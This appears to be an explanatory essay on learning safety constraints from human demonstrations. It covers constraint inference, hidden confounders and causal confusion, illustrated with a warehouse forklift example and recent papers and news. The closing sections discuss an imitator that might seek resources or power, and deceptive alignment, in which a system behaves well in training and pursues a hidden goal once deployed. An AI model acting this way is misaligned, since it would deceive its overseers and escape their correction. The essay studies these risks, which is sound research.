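Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason that if an optimal expert passes up a route that better meets its objective, that route must break a constraint. Their method generates such routes, then looks for a set of forbidden cells that every demonstration avoids and every better route enters. A grid of 25 cells has about 33 million possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations alone narrowed these to 256, and adding the better routes narrowed them to three. Two cells remained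 in doubt because no better route passed through one without the other.

They also prove that the learner can be certain only about the outer edge of a forbidden region, no deeper than the expert can move in one time step. A shortcut through the middle also crosses the edge, so a ban on the edge alone would explain why the expert avoided the shortcut. The overseer's log might therefore show that the mouth of aisle 7 is closed, but not whether the floor halfway along is dangerous. This uncertainty would matter if the managers cut a new door into the middle of the aisle.

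In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), the learner adds constraints one at a time, choosing whichever makes the demonstrations most probable. Forbidding aisle 7 would make the ten trips about ten million times more probable if the aisle were the better route, and about 1% more probable if it were 20 points worse. Forbidding an aisle the overseer hadn't entered never makes the trips less probable, so without a stopping rule, the method would eventually forbid all such aisles.

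Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn constraint inference into a game that works with neural networks. If J(π, c) is the total of a constraint function c over a run of policy π, each round has two steps:

1. Train a policy π to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. Choose the constraint c that maximises J(π, c) − J(πₑ, c), averaged over the policies trained so far, where πₑ is the expert's policy.

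In the first round, the learner might drive straight down aisle 7. The second step then penalises being in aisle 7, because the learner goes there and the overseer doesn't. The constraint works much like the discriminator in adversarial imitation, except that the learner only has to be as safe as the expert and needn't otherwise behave like it.

Kim and colleagues assume that the true constraint is among the candidates. They prove that in at least one round, a policy trained under the learned constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint no more than the expert does, apart from an error that shrinks with more rounds. The learned constraint may still be wrong in places the expert never goes.

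Inferring what is forbidden depends on knowing the reward, and many rewards could explain the same driving. If the overseer avoids aisle 7 because its bumps damage the load, and the assumed reward leaves out damage, the learner will wrongly conclude that the aisle is forbidden.

### Why one task forbids too much

Many training methods reward a policy for acting randomly, so the learner occasionally visits each state it can reach. The second step of the game then favors forbidding every state the expert never visited. Such a constraint does no harm on the demonstrated task but may make other tasks impossible.

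Demonstrations of several tasks help because a place that looks forbidden during one task may be on the expert's usual route in another. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so violated the true constraint, which the learner didn't know. Each of ten tasks led from the left of the maze to a different place on the right. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks approximately reproduced the real walls, and after one round the learner matched the expert's performance and safety on every task.

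Determining a constraint completely takes far more variety. Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, each limited by the constraint. For a warehouse with 100 positions and four actions in each, that means 400 policies. They consider this too demanding and prove a weaker result for a learner whose future tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The number of demonstrated tasks it needs then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. But this result guarantees safety only on average. If one job in a thousand gives the learner a reason to enter aisle 7 and the log contains no such job, the learner may enter the aisle the first time that job comes up.

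### A constraint that depends on the truck

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods recover the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the set of failures themselves, such as positions in which the truck has hit a rack. An expert who never hits a rack also never enters a state that must end in hitting one, so a learner can't tell from safe demonstrations whether only the failures are forbidden or the whole larger set is.

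Suppose an aisle ends at a rack and the overseer's truck can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. At 4 metres per second it needs 4 metres to stop, so the learned constraint forbids being within 4 metres of the rack at that speed. A heavier truck that brakes half as hard needs 8 metres. At the same speed and 6 metres from the rack, the heavier truck satisfies the constraint but is bound to crash.

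Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) nevertheless report in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that their learned constraints transferred to agents with different bodies. The two findings are compatible if the new agent can stop or turn almost at once, because few states then lie between safety and failure.

Qadri and colleagues' main theorem compares only the states that the learner and expert visit, so it applies to a log without actions. But it assumes an expert who acts partly at random and eventually visits every safe state, so any state the expert never visits must be unsafe. A real overseer leaves large parts of the warehouse unexplored, and some of those parts may be safe.

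### Imagining the unsafe alternatives

In Kim and colleagues' method, the learner finds out what is tempting by trying it, which is dangerous outside a simulator. Other methods use existing records of unsafe behaviour, which someone must first collect. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (October 2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid both:

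1. The learner fits a model of the dynamics to the expert's states and actions.
2. It takes a short stretch of a demonstration, adds random changes to the expert's actions, and predicts the result with the model.
3. If the altered version would have earned more reward, including an estimate of later reward, the learner labels it as breaking the constraint.
4. It trains a network on these labels. A second training term uses the mathematical conditions for an optimum: where a small change to the expert's path would earn more, the constraint must be what prevents it.

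For instance, the model might predict that cutting a corner closer to a rack saves a second. Since the overseer never cuts the corner, the learner labels the space near the rack as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues prove that the labels are correct if the expert is optimal and both the model and the estimate of later reward are exact.

In four simulated mazes, the area in both the learned and the true forbidden regions, divided by the area in either, averaged 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data from possibly unsafe policies. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. For example, a robot based on the four-legged Ant broke its constraint on 15 of every 1,000 steps instead of 82, which is still too often for a forklift.

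The model is least reliable away from the demonstrations, which is where the method uses it. If the model wrongly predicts that a manoeuvre saves time, the learner will treat the manoeuvre as forbidden even if the expert avoided it only because it is slow.

### Staying within mixtures of safe behaviour

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee safety. A learner using this method doesn't look for a constraint, but relies on the inferred reward to include a penalty for unsafe behaviour.

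In warehouse terms, their example has two aisles with weak floors, each of which can safely carry at most half of the trips, so the only safe policy is to split the trips evenly. An even split is optimal only if the reward is the same for both aisles, but then sending every truck down one aisle is also optimal. Knowing the task reward doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the aisles are equally quick on Monday, the second is worth a point more on Tuesday, and the overseer splits the trips evenly on both days. A one-point penalty on the second aisle would make the even split optimal on Tuesday, but it would also make that aisle the worse choice on Monday.

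The proof relies on constraints that limit how often something may happen. A large enough penalty would work for an outright ban, but the demonstrations may not show how large it has to be. In a driving simulator, learners that used inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. They did worse when the task changed, probably because the penalty was then the wrong size.

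Lindner and colleagues' own method, CoCoRL, doesn't need to know what any of the demonstrators wanted. It assumes that every demonstration was safe and that each safety cost is a weighted sum of known features. Let f(π) be a policy's feature totals, φ the unknown weights and ξ the unknown limit. If the learner's totals are a mixture of the demonstrators' totals, with shares λ₁ to λₖ that add up to one, then

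φ · f(π) = λ₁ φ · f(π₁) + … + λₖ φ · f(πₖ) ≤ ξ

because every term φ · f(πᵢ) is at most ξ. The learner is therefore safe whatever φ and ξ are. Within these mixtures, it can pursue any new reward.

This makes the learner extremely cautious. Suppose one driver makes ten sharp turns and two passes near pedestrians in a shift, and another makes two sharp turns and ten passes. CoCoRL allows six of each but not two of each, although two of each sounds safer. This is because it has no information about which features are harmful, and a lower total would be worse for a feature such as brake tests. Lindner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe.

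In a test of CoCoRL at a simulated crossroads, the demonstrations showed cars turning left and right, and the learner then had to drive straight on. It remained safe, including in a separate test where the surrounding drivers became much more aggressive, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the training algorithm couldn't find a policy within the permitted mixtures, the car stopped before the junction.

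### What an unbroken vase reveals

A learner can sometimes infer what people avoid without watching them at all. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that enters a room where Alice has been living and sees an intact vase in the middle of the floor. If someone who didn't care about the vase had a 10% chance of knocking it over each day, it would survive 30 days only 4% of the time, so finding it intact suggests that Alice has been walking around it. If the vase stood in a corner where such a person had only a 0.1% chance of breaking it each day, it would survive 97% of the time, and finding it intact would be almost no evidence that Alice avoids it. Like the empty aisle, the intact vase is informative only if someone who didn't care would probably have behaved differently.

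The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that Alice was Boltzmann-rational and acted for T steps before the robot arrived. Her reward is θ · f(s), a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the number of broken vases. The probability of the present state s₀ is a sum over every history that could have led to it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over all histories that end in s₀

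RLSP adjusts the weights θ to maximize this probability. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one its designers gave it, which might be only for reaching a door.

Shah and colleagues tried this in five small grid worlds:

- **A vase on the way to a door.** The robot walked round it.
- **A moving toy train.** The robot left the train alone. A rival method that penalised any change to the room immediately broke the train, to keep it in the same place.
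- **Apples in a basket.** The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more.
- **A missing battery and a running train.** The robot inferred that it was allowed to use up the remaining battery to keep the train running.
- **A vase far from Alice's path.** The robot broke it. Alice would never have gone near this vase, so its survival showed nothing about her wishes.

In the last world, the robot avoided the vase if it didn't know where Alice had started. It then considered histories in which she would have passed the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she had taken care not to break it. Knowing less about Alice made the robot safer, but only because it inferred that she had been careful when she may not have needed to be.

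When RLSP overestimates T, the number of steps Alice has been acting, it learns what to avoid better than what to do. An intact vase becomes stronger evidence that Alice was careful, because it seems to have survived for longer, but two apples picked in a supposed 100 steps suggest that she hardly wants apples.

The method also needs known dynamics, hand-written features and a world small enough to list every history. It infers preferences only about things people have influenced. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air, but RLSP wouldn't infer this because human effort didn't put the oxygen there.

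*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robots, for which listing every history is impossible. Its method, Deep RLSP, still needs a simulator, but it learns the features and trains one model to predict the last action and another to predict the state before it. The learner uses these models to simulate backwards from the observed state, then simulates forwards again under its current estimate of the reward, and adjusts that estimate until the backward and forward simulations agree.

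Deep RLSP learned to balance a cheetah robot on its front leg from a single observed state, which included the speeds of the robot's joints. It balanced fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. When it learned to run forwards from one state, it scored 4,591, compared with the expert's 13,236. A much simpler method, which rewarded the robot for staying similar to the observed state, scored 6,466. Evidently, a single state of a running robot contains most of the information needed to run, and reconstructing the past added little. These tests also measured skills, so they don't show that Deep RLSP can learn what to avoid.

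### Constraints on states and constraints on actions

These methods differ in how well they would work with the ceiling camera's log:

| Method | What else the learner must know or have | Are recorded states enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | The cost of each route, and the dynamics | Yes, if the cost and the constraint depend only on states |
| Kim and colleagues | The reward for each task | Yes, for constraints on states, although their experiments also cloned the expert's actions to speed up training |
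| Zhang and colleagues | The reward | No, because the method learns the dynamics from the expert's actions and then alters those actions |
| CoCoRL | The relevant features, and that every demonstration was safe | Yes, if the features depend only on states |
| RLSP | The dynamics and the relevant features | Yes, a single state |

"Never enter aisle 7" is a constraint on states, c(s). A record of visited states is enough to learn it, as with the state-only rewards of Zeng and colleagues. Some bans on actions also show up in the log through the actions' effects. For example, if the camera recorded the height of the forks, the log would show whether the overseer ever raised them while moving.

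"Test the brake before moving off" is a constraint on actions, c(s, a). Constraint inference could learn it from a log of the pedals. Skipping the test would save time, but the overseer never skips it, so skipping it must be forbidden. Constraint inference can't learn the rule from a log of positions, because a test that takes no measurable time doesn't show up there. CoCoRL's guarantee doesn't help either, because it covers only costs that depend on the listed features.

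If the brake test takes two seconds, the log will show the overseer's truck standing still for two seconds longer than the task requires. This pause can mislead the learner, who could correctly infer that moving off at once is forbidden, but then wait two seconds and drive away without testing the brakes.

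## When the expert knows something the learner cannot see

The ban on aisle 7 applied to every trip, but some careful behaviour depends on information that changes from one trip to the next. Suppose a colleague radios the overseer on 20% of trips to warn that somebody is on foot in the shorter aisle. The overseer takes the longer route on those trips and the shorter one on the rest. The learner has no radio, and the ceiling camera doesn't show people on foot.

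A learner that matches the log takes the longer route on 20% of trips too, but on a random 20%:

| Share of all trips | Somebody in the shorter aisle | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer takes the longer route | 20% | 0% |
| Overseer takes the shorter route | 0% | 80% |
| Learner takes the longer route | 4% | 16% |
| Learner takes the shorter route | 16% | 64% |

The learner's route frequencies match the overseer's exactly, so no discriminator could tell their logs apart. But on 16% of trips the learner drives into an aisle where someone is on foot, which the overseer never does.

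A hidden cause that affects both a choice and its outcome is a *confounder*. Here, the person on foot affects both which route the overseer chooses and how dangerous the shorter route is. Equal transition frequencies guarantee equal reward only if the reward depends on the recorded transitions alone, but this danger also depends on the person on foot, whom the camera doesn't record.

A learner without a radio could stay safe by always taking the longer route, but adversarial imitation would train it not to. If it took the longer route on 95% of trips, it would receive a reward of 0.19 for that route and 2.83 for the shorter one.

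Showing the person to the discriminator doesn't help unless the learner also sees the person before it chooses. Suppose only the discriminator saw footage of the aisle, and it judged whole trips. Detours when the aisle is clear would also count as mismatches, and the aisle is clear on most trips, so the learner would match the overseer most closely, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, if it took the longer route on only about 6% of trips. It would then enter the occupied aisle on about 19% of trips.

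### Which hidden causes matter

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test for whether imitation can succeed despite hidden information. It uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

1. Draw the diagram, including the hidden variables and the reward.
2. Delete the arrows that leave the expert's action.
3. Look for a set of variables, all visible to the learner before it acts, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.

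If such a set of variables z exists, the learner can do as well as the expert by copying the expert's probability of each action x given z, π(x | z) = P(x | z). If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee success.

The radio example fails the test. Its diagram has arrows from the person to the overseer's route (by way of the radio), from the person to the reward, and from the route to the reward. Deleting the arrow from the route to the reward leaves the path route ← person → reward, and the learner observes nothing between its two ends.

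Suppose the radio carries football scores, and the overseer superstitiously takes the longer route whenever the home team is losing. The score affects the route but has no arrow to the reward, so the diagram passes the test. A learner that takes the longer route on a random 20% of trips does just as well as the overseer. The original diagram would also pass if the overseer relied on a warning lamp that the learner could see, because the lamp would block the path.

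Somebody has to know enough about the expert's situation to draw the right causal diagram, because the log of positions looks the same whether the expert's radio carries warnings or football scores.

One example from the research is a learner trained on drone footage of a motorway. Drivers react to the tail lights of the car in front, which the drone can't see. In a simplified version, the driver's average reward is 1, but a learner that perfectly copies the recorded behaviour averages only 0.5.

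Using more of the visible information can make imitation worse. In a second version of the driving example, the speed of the car in front passes the test by itself, but fails when combined with the braking of a car to the left. That braking is a collider because it depends on both the hidden tail light and the weather. The weather also affects the reward. The gap between the learner's and the driver's reward distributions was 0.002 with the speed alone and 0.29 with both inputs.

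When a diagram alone doesn't guarantee that imitation is possible, the data sometimes still allow it. In one example, the expert takes action 0 82% of the time and succeeds 82% of the time. A learner that took action 0 at random 82% of the time would succeed only about 70% of the time. But the action affects the result only through a recorded intermediate step, so the learner can work out each action's effect. It finds that always taking action 0 succeeds 82% of the time, which matches the expert's success rate even though the expert sometimes acts differently.

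### Inferred rewards and longer tasks

Inferring a reward doesn't avoid confounding, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) shows with another driving example. In the warehouse, the overseer enters the shorter aisle only when it is empty, so that aisle has a perfect safety record in the overseer's log. A learner that inferred a reward for quick, safe trips and trusted that record would always take the shorter aisle. It would meet somebody on 20% of trips, which is worse than if it had copied the overseer's route frequencies.

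Bareinboim and colleagues also describe a version of the test for sequences of actions. A learner can fail at an early step and still match the expert if its later actions make the early one irrelevant. For example, the truck's first turn wouldn't matter if a second junction, with a visible warning lamp, always came before the place where people walk.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies these ideas to tasks lasting hundreds of steps. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass. A hidden wind disturbs the compass and also pushes the robot. In the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns. When the wind changes, a learner that relies on the compass turns into walls.

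Methods that ignored the causal structure almost never reached the goal. Cloning from suitable inputs, which exclude the compass, achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze and 71% in a large one, but only 31% when a humanoid had to cross a maze. Two new methods, which also practise in the environment, averaged about 90% across the tasks. Strictly speaking, the maze fails the test because the robot's orientation is hidden, so failing the test doesn't always lead to bad results. The new methods need the expert's actions and a causal diagram, and they assume that influences fade within a fixed number of steps.

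In these examples, the expert knows what the learner is missing. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also allows for disturbances hidden from both expert and learner, and uses the earlier part of each trajectory to correct for them.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A learner can also go wrong when it sees everything it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive by cloning. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's braking very well, but when the network itself is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes,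 so the network doesn't brake.

The researchers tested this effect, which they call *causal confusion*, on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one learner an extra input showing the previous action, which in the games was a small number on the screen. A second learner had the same network and demonstrations but not the extra input. Both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't seen. With enough demonstrations, the second learner approached the expert's score, whereas the first needed many more or never got there. In Pong, the first learner scored lower than the second even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

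De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an experiment by Wang, Devin and others, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't. But it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely.

To fix this, de Haan and colleagues train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then look for the right subset either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policy's actions differ most between subsets, or by running the policy with different subsets and comparing total scores. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so the method estimates how much each input helps instead of trying every combination.

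On the two control tasks, a few dozen scored runs were enough to recover most of the lost performance. GAIL, which also corrects the error through practice, needed about 1,500 runs on one of those tasks. Asking the expert helped on the control tasks but not on the Atari games. The method also works less well when each input mixes several facts about the situation, as the pixels of an image do.

Later remedies need less help. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method for learners that copy the previous action, which needs no access to the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the starting state to find misleading inputs. Their method needs no questions to the expert, no reward and no causal diagram, and they prove that under certain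 assumptions it never removes an input the expert uses. They demonstrate it on two simple control tasks.

Causal confusion can still occur when a recording leaves out the actions, because the brake light is part of the state. A learner that infers the driver's braking from changes in speed and then clones it can learn to brake only once the light is on.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A model that predicts what an expert will do next can also act, by carrying out its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this goes wrong when the expert knew something the model doesn't. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize, and the expert knows which one and always opens it. A model trained on recordings correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts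 with certainty that the prize is inside.

The mistake is a single extra factor in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model sees next. If the expert acted, then

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

If the model chose the action itself, without knowing θ, the action is no evidence about θ and its factor drops out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action that the model chose for itself.

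Ortega and colleagues also tried an example with a five-lever slot machine. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls the third lever and wins nothing. The probability that this lever is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's raises it to 33%, so it becomes more confident in the lever after losing. In three sample runs of 20 pulls, a model that made this mistake got stuck on a wrong lever twice, while a model that used the second formula settled on the best lever every time.

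The same thing can happen with the radio if the log includes actions. Suppose the overseer presses a talk button to acknowledge each warning. A model trained on this log presses the button on a random 20% of trips and then takes the longer route, as if a warning had come. On the other trips, it infers that the aisle is clear because it didn't press the button. If a sensor at the aisle then gives a signal that is five times as likely when somebody is there, the chance of a person should rise from 20% to 56%, but the model's estimate stays at zero. Leaving the button out of the log would prevent this mistake, although the model could still treat its own choice of route as evidence about the aisle.

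Language models have this problem too, according to Ortega and colleagues, because a model that treats its own words as if a knowledgeable person had written them will take them as evidence. They imagine a restaurant's AI that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction, and then repeats the mistake. The effect is small when the model's observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

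More recordings don't solve the problem. If the model opens the left box where the recorded expert opened the right one, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording in which the expert opened the left box doesn't help, because the prize was on the left that time. Training works if an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would do at each point the model reaches. The model then learns to infer the hidden fact only from the results of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

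### Mistakes or missing information

A learner that sees the overseer take different routes in situations that look identical may attribute the variation to mistakes by the overseer. If it assumes the overseer is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.35, it will infer that the shorter route is 4 points better and that the overseer picks the wrong route on a fifth of trips.

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) use the example of doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data set leaves out blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. The researchers instead assume that the doctors are nearly always right and estimate how much missing information would be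 needed to explain their choices.

The method first fits one reward for all patients, using only the recorded data. Then, keeping that reward fixed, it finds the smallest extra reward for each patient that makes the doctors' choices look optimal. In a simulated navigation task where the expert used one yes-or-no fact hidden from the learner to choose its turns, the average size of this extra reward was 1.2. With two independent hidden facts, it was 2.7.

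They also applied the method to 1,684 intensive-care admissions of patients with low blood pressure, from the MIMIC-IV database. Each hour, doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

| Information given to the learner | Treatments matched with one reward | Treatments matched with extra rewards | Average size of extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
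| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The extra reward shrank when the learner received useful measurements but hardly changed when it received weakly predictive ones. This supports using the size of the extra reward as a measure of missing information. Even when the learner had every recorded measurement, a single reward left more than a third of the treatments unexplained. Doctors may have relied on things the database doesn't contain, such as how a patient looked.

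The 90% figures don't show that the method could predict treatments for a new patient, because the method fits the extra reward to each patient's own treatments and is then checked against those same treatments. It also assumes that the doctors were right, so it would attribute their mistakes or personal habits to missing information.

### What recorded actions, questions and practice can repair

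An action log can't replace the missing radio, but it can help when the overseer's actions cancel out a hidden difference. Suppose heavy and light pallets look the same on camera. The overseer half-presses the brake with a light pallet and fully presses it with a heavy one, so the truck always stops in the same distance. The footage doesn't show that the loads differ, but an action log would show the different brake presses. Without the log, a learner that has practised only with light pallets will half-press the brake with a heavy one too, and may take twice the distance to stop.

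A pedal log would show two different pressures in situations that otherwise look the same. From this, the managers could tell that the overseer knows something that isn't visible on camera, though the learner still wouldn't know how heavy the next pallet is. Practising with heavy pallets would also help, because the learner could see the truck slowing too little and press harder.

Asking the overseer what to do works well for causal confusion, because the learner already has the right information and only needs to find out which inputs matter. It helps less when the learner has no radio. An overseer who rode along could correct every wrong turn, but after the overseer left, the learner still would not know when a warning had come. Asking why the overseer took the longer route would be more useful, because the managers would then learn about the radio and could fit one to the truck.

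The learner can't get the warnings from practice either. If somebody scored each trip for safety, the learner could find out that the shorter aisle is sometimes dangerous, and then always take the longer route. But it would first have to drive into the shorter aisle while somebody was on foot there.

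## Whether the gap matters for AI trained on human behaviour

The ceiling camera's log leaves out everything the overseer does with the pedals and levers. Most AI systems learn from richer records of people than this, and different kinds of records leave out different things.

### What current training data record

Text contains the writer's actions in full but rarely the writer's deliberation. A doctor's email telling a patient to stop taking a tablet doesn't show which other causes of the patient's symptoms the doctor considered, or the more alarming sentence they typed and deleted.

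Video of people at work doesn't record the commands sent to their muscles. According to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026), thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras, and AI companies buy the footage to develop robots. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes a housewife who straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes, earning just over two dollars per hour of video.

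An article in The Wire explains that head cameras are appealing because they accurately capture how people position their hands, whereas simulators still represent an object's weight and its response to touch poorly. But a camera doesn't record weight or touch either. Suppose a textile worker pinches each folded shirt to feel for a stray pin. The video shows the pinch but not how hard the worker pressed (part of the action) or what the worker's fingers felt (part of the state). A robot could copy the movement perfectly and still pack a shirt with a pin in it. As with the two pilots' nudges and nods, the developers might not realise that the pinch was part of the job. According to IBTimes UK's *Indian Factory Workers Wear GoPros to Train AI Robots* (2026), some workers say nobody told them the footage would train machines, so they had no reason to explain such a step aloud.

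The developers of VideoAgentTrek and FDM-1 infer most key presses and mouse movements from screen recordings, while Meta set out to record them directly. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company told US staff in April that new software would log their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens. An internal memo said that Meta's models struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

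A keystroke log could matter for safety because it records precautions that barely show on screen. Suppose an office worker saves a spreadsheet with a keyboard shortcut before running a script that might crash the program. Saving barely changes the screen, so a model that labels the actions in a video could easily miss it, and an agent trained on those labels would run scripts without saving first.

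But Meta's log would have had gaps too. With only occasional snapshots, it would often have recorded an action without its full context. Staff could also pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. That protects their privacy, but if they used the pause as intended, the log would contain few examples of people handling passwords or payment details, which call for particular care.

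Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also told staff that agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". This is close to learning from an overseer. The log would record that somebody took over from the agent and what they did next, but the agent would still have to infer what worried them.

On 22 June, Meta paused the programme after everyone in the company had been able to access sensitive staff data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). It is unclear whether the data trained any model. In leaked audio quoted by Quartz (2026), somebody defending the programme said that the company was feeding the data into "the AI model". But Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that Meta had not explained how it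 used the data or whether it had trained models on them. By then the suspension had lasted at least two months.

### An AI that does only what its user would do

An AI that copies people closely enough may not need to know their reasons. In "Against mimicry" on Arbital, Christiano describes a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would.

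Christiano answers some early objections. If it's unclear what it means for a person to be in the AI's situation, we can imagine the person operating the AI by remote control. If the person isn't good at the task, the AI can copy a person who has help from another AI. If the person has information that the AI lacks, the AI can predict what the person would do given only the AI's own sensor readings.

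This version of the argument assumes that actions are available to learn from, because remote control records them. If the AI learns only from states, the strongest possible guarantee is that it will never bring about a recorded state that its user wouldn't, and a forklift could meet that guarantee without ever testing its brakes.

Even with recorded actions, the answer about extra information is weaker than it looks. A copycat that couldn't hear the overseer's radio warnings would correctly predict how often the overseer takes the longer route. But it would still sometimes drive into an occupied aisle, which the overseer never does.

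Christiano's own objection is that most machines can't match human performance exactly. As the block-stacking example showed, such a machine may imitate a person most closely by failing every time, while the behaviour we want from it is something the person never does. Christiano concludes that we can't guarantee that an imitator will do only what its user would, and that we shouldn't want to. This objection applies whether or not the learner sees the person's actions.

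Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced program trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. A program that did both would therefore be imitating people extremely badly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

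This argument mostly holds even when the learner never sees the actions. Taking control of humanity would change the world so much that a record of states alone would distinguish it from ordinary human behaviour. But the argument assumes that a program that imitates people well in recorded situations will also do so in new ones. It also doesn't rule out smaller harms. For example, many people drive off without testing their brakes, so a program driving a forklift could skip the test and still be imitating people well.

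### Copying somebody who plans

People plan, so a program that predicts their decisions well probably has to learn something like planning. In 2019, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that this could make imitation dangerous. The program won't learn exactly how people plan, and it might miss the limits on human planning. A person may look only a few days ahead and be satisfied with a modest result. A program that planned without such limits could have reason to gain resources or power in pursuit of an aim nobody gave it.

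Suppose the overseer plans only to the end of the shift and sometimes gives up the last free charger to a colleague whose truck is nearly flat. A program that planned to maximise its own deliveries over a year would almost always keep the charger. If the learner saw only quiet weeks with chargers to spare, both kinds of planning would fit the log equally well, and a learner that preferred simple explanations might conclude that the overseer plans without limits.

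Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all its data. It would be oddly complicated to conclude that people act like people in most situations but pursue a goal with unlimited thoroughness in a few. Even the most thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to make sure the paper gets finished.

In the charger example, evidence can quickly outweigh simplicity. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of unlimited planning, because it is simpler. When a colleague needs the charger, the overseer gives it up half the time, but an unlimited planner would do so only 1% of the time. Each time the overseer gives up the charger, the odds shift by a factor of 50 towards limited planning. After this happens twice, the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of limited planning.

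Krueger has suggested that neural networks may not learn in this orderly way. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the limits people place on planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small correction that improves its predictions, but their argument, which is theoretical like Krueger's, doesn't show how long the correction would take.

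The missing actions affect this dispute because they can change whether the learner acts in the world during training. A learner that clones recorded or inferred actions doesn't act until somebody deploys it, so a dangerous period during training may do no harm. But a learner that has to practise, as in adversarial imitation, acts throughout its training.

The reply that human planning looks different from unlimited planning also works only if the difference appears in the record. A learner can't tell from a log of only the overseer's truck whether the overseer asked a colleague for the charger or simply unplugged the colleague's truck.

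### Aims hidden inside the learner

Some arguments against imitation concern the possibility that part of the program pursues its own goal. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and others described *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training so that training won't change its goal, then pursues that goal once it is in use. Their examples involve reinforcement learning, as Cohen and Hutter point out before adapting the argument to imitation. In their version, a network might contain a planner that has it imitate people accurately until the developers deploy it.

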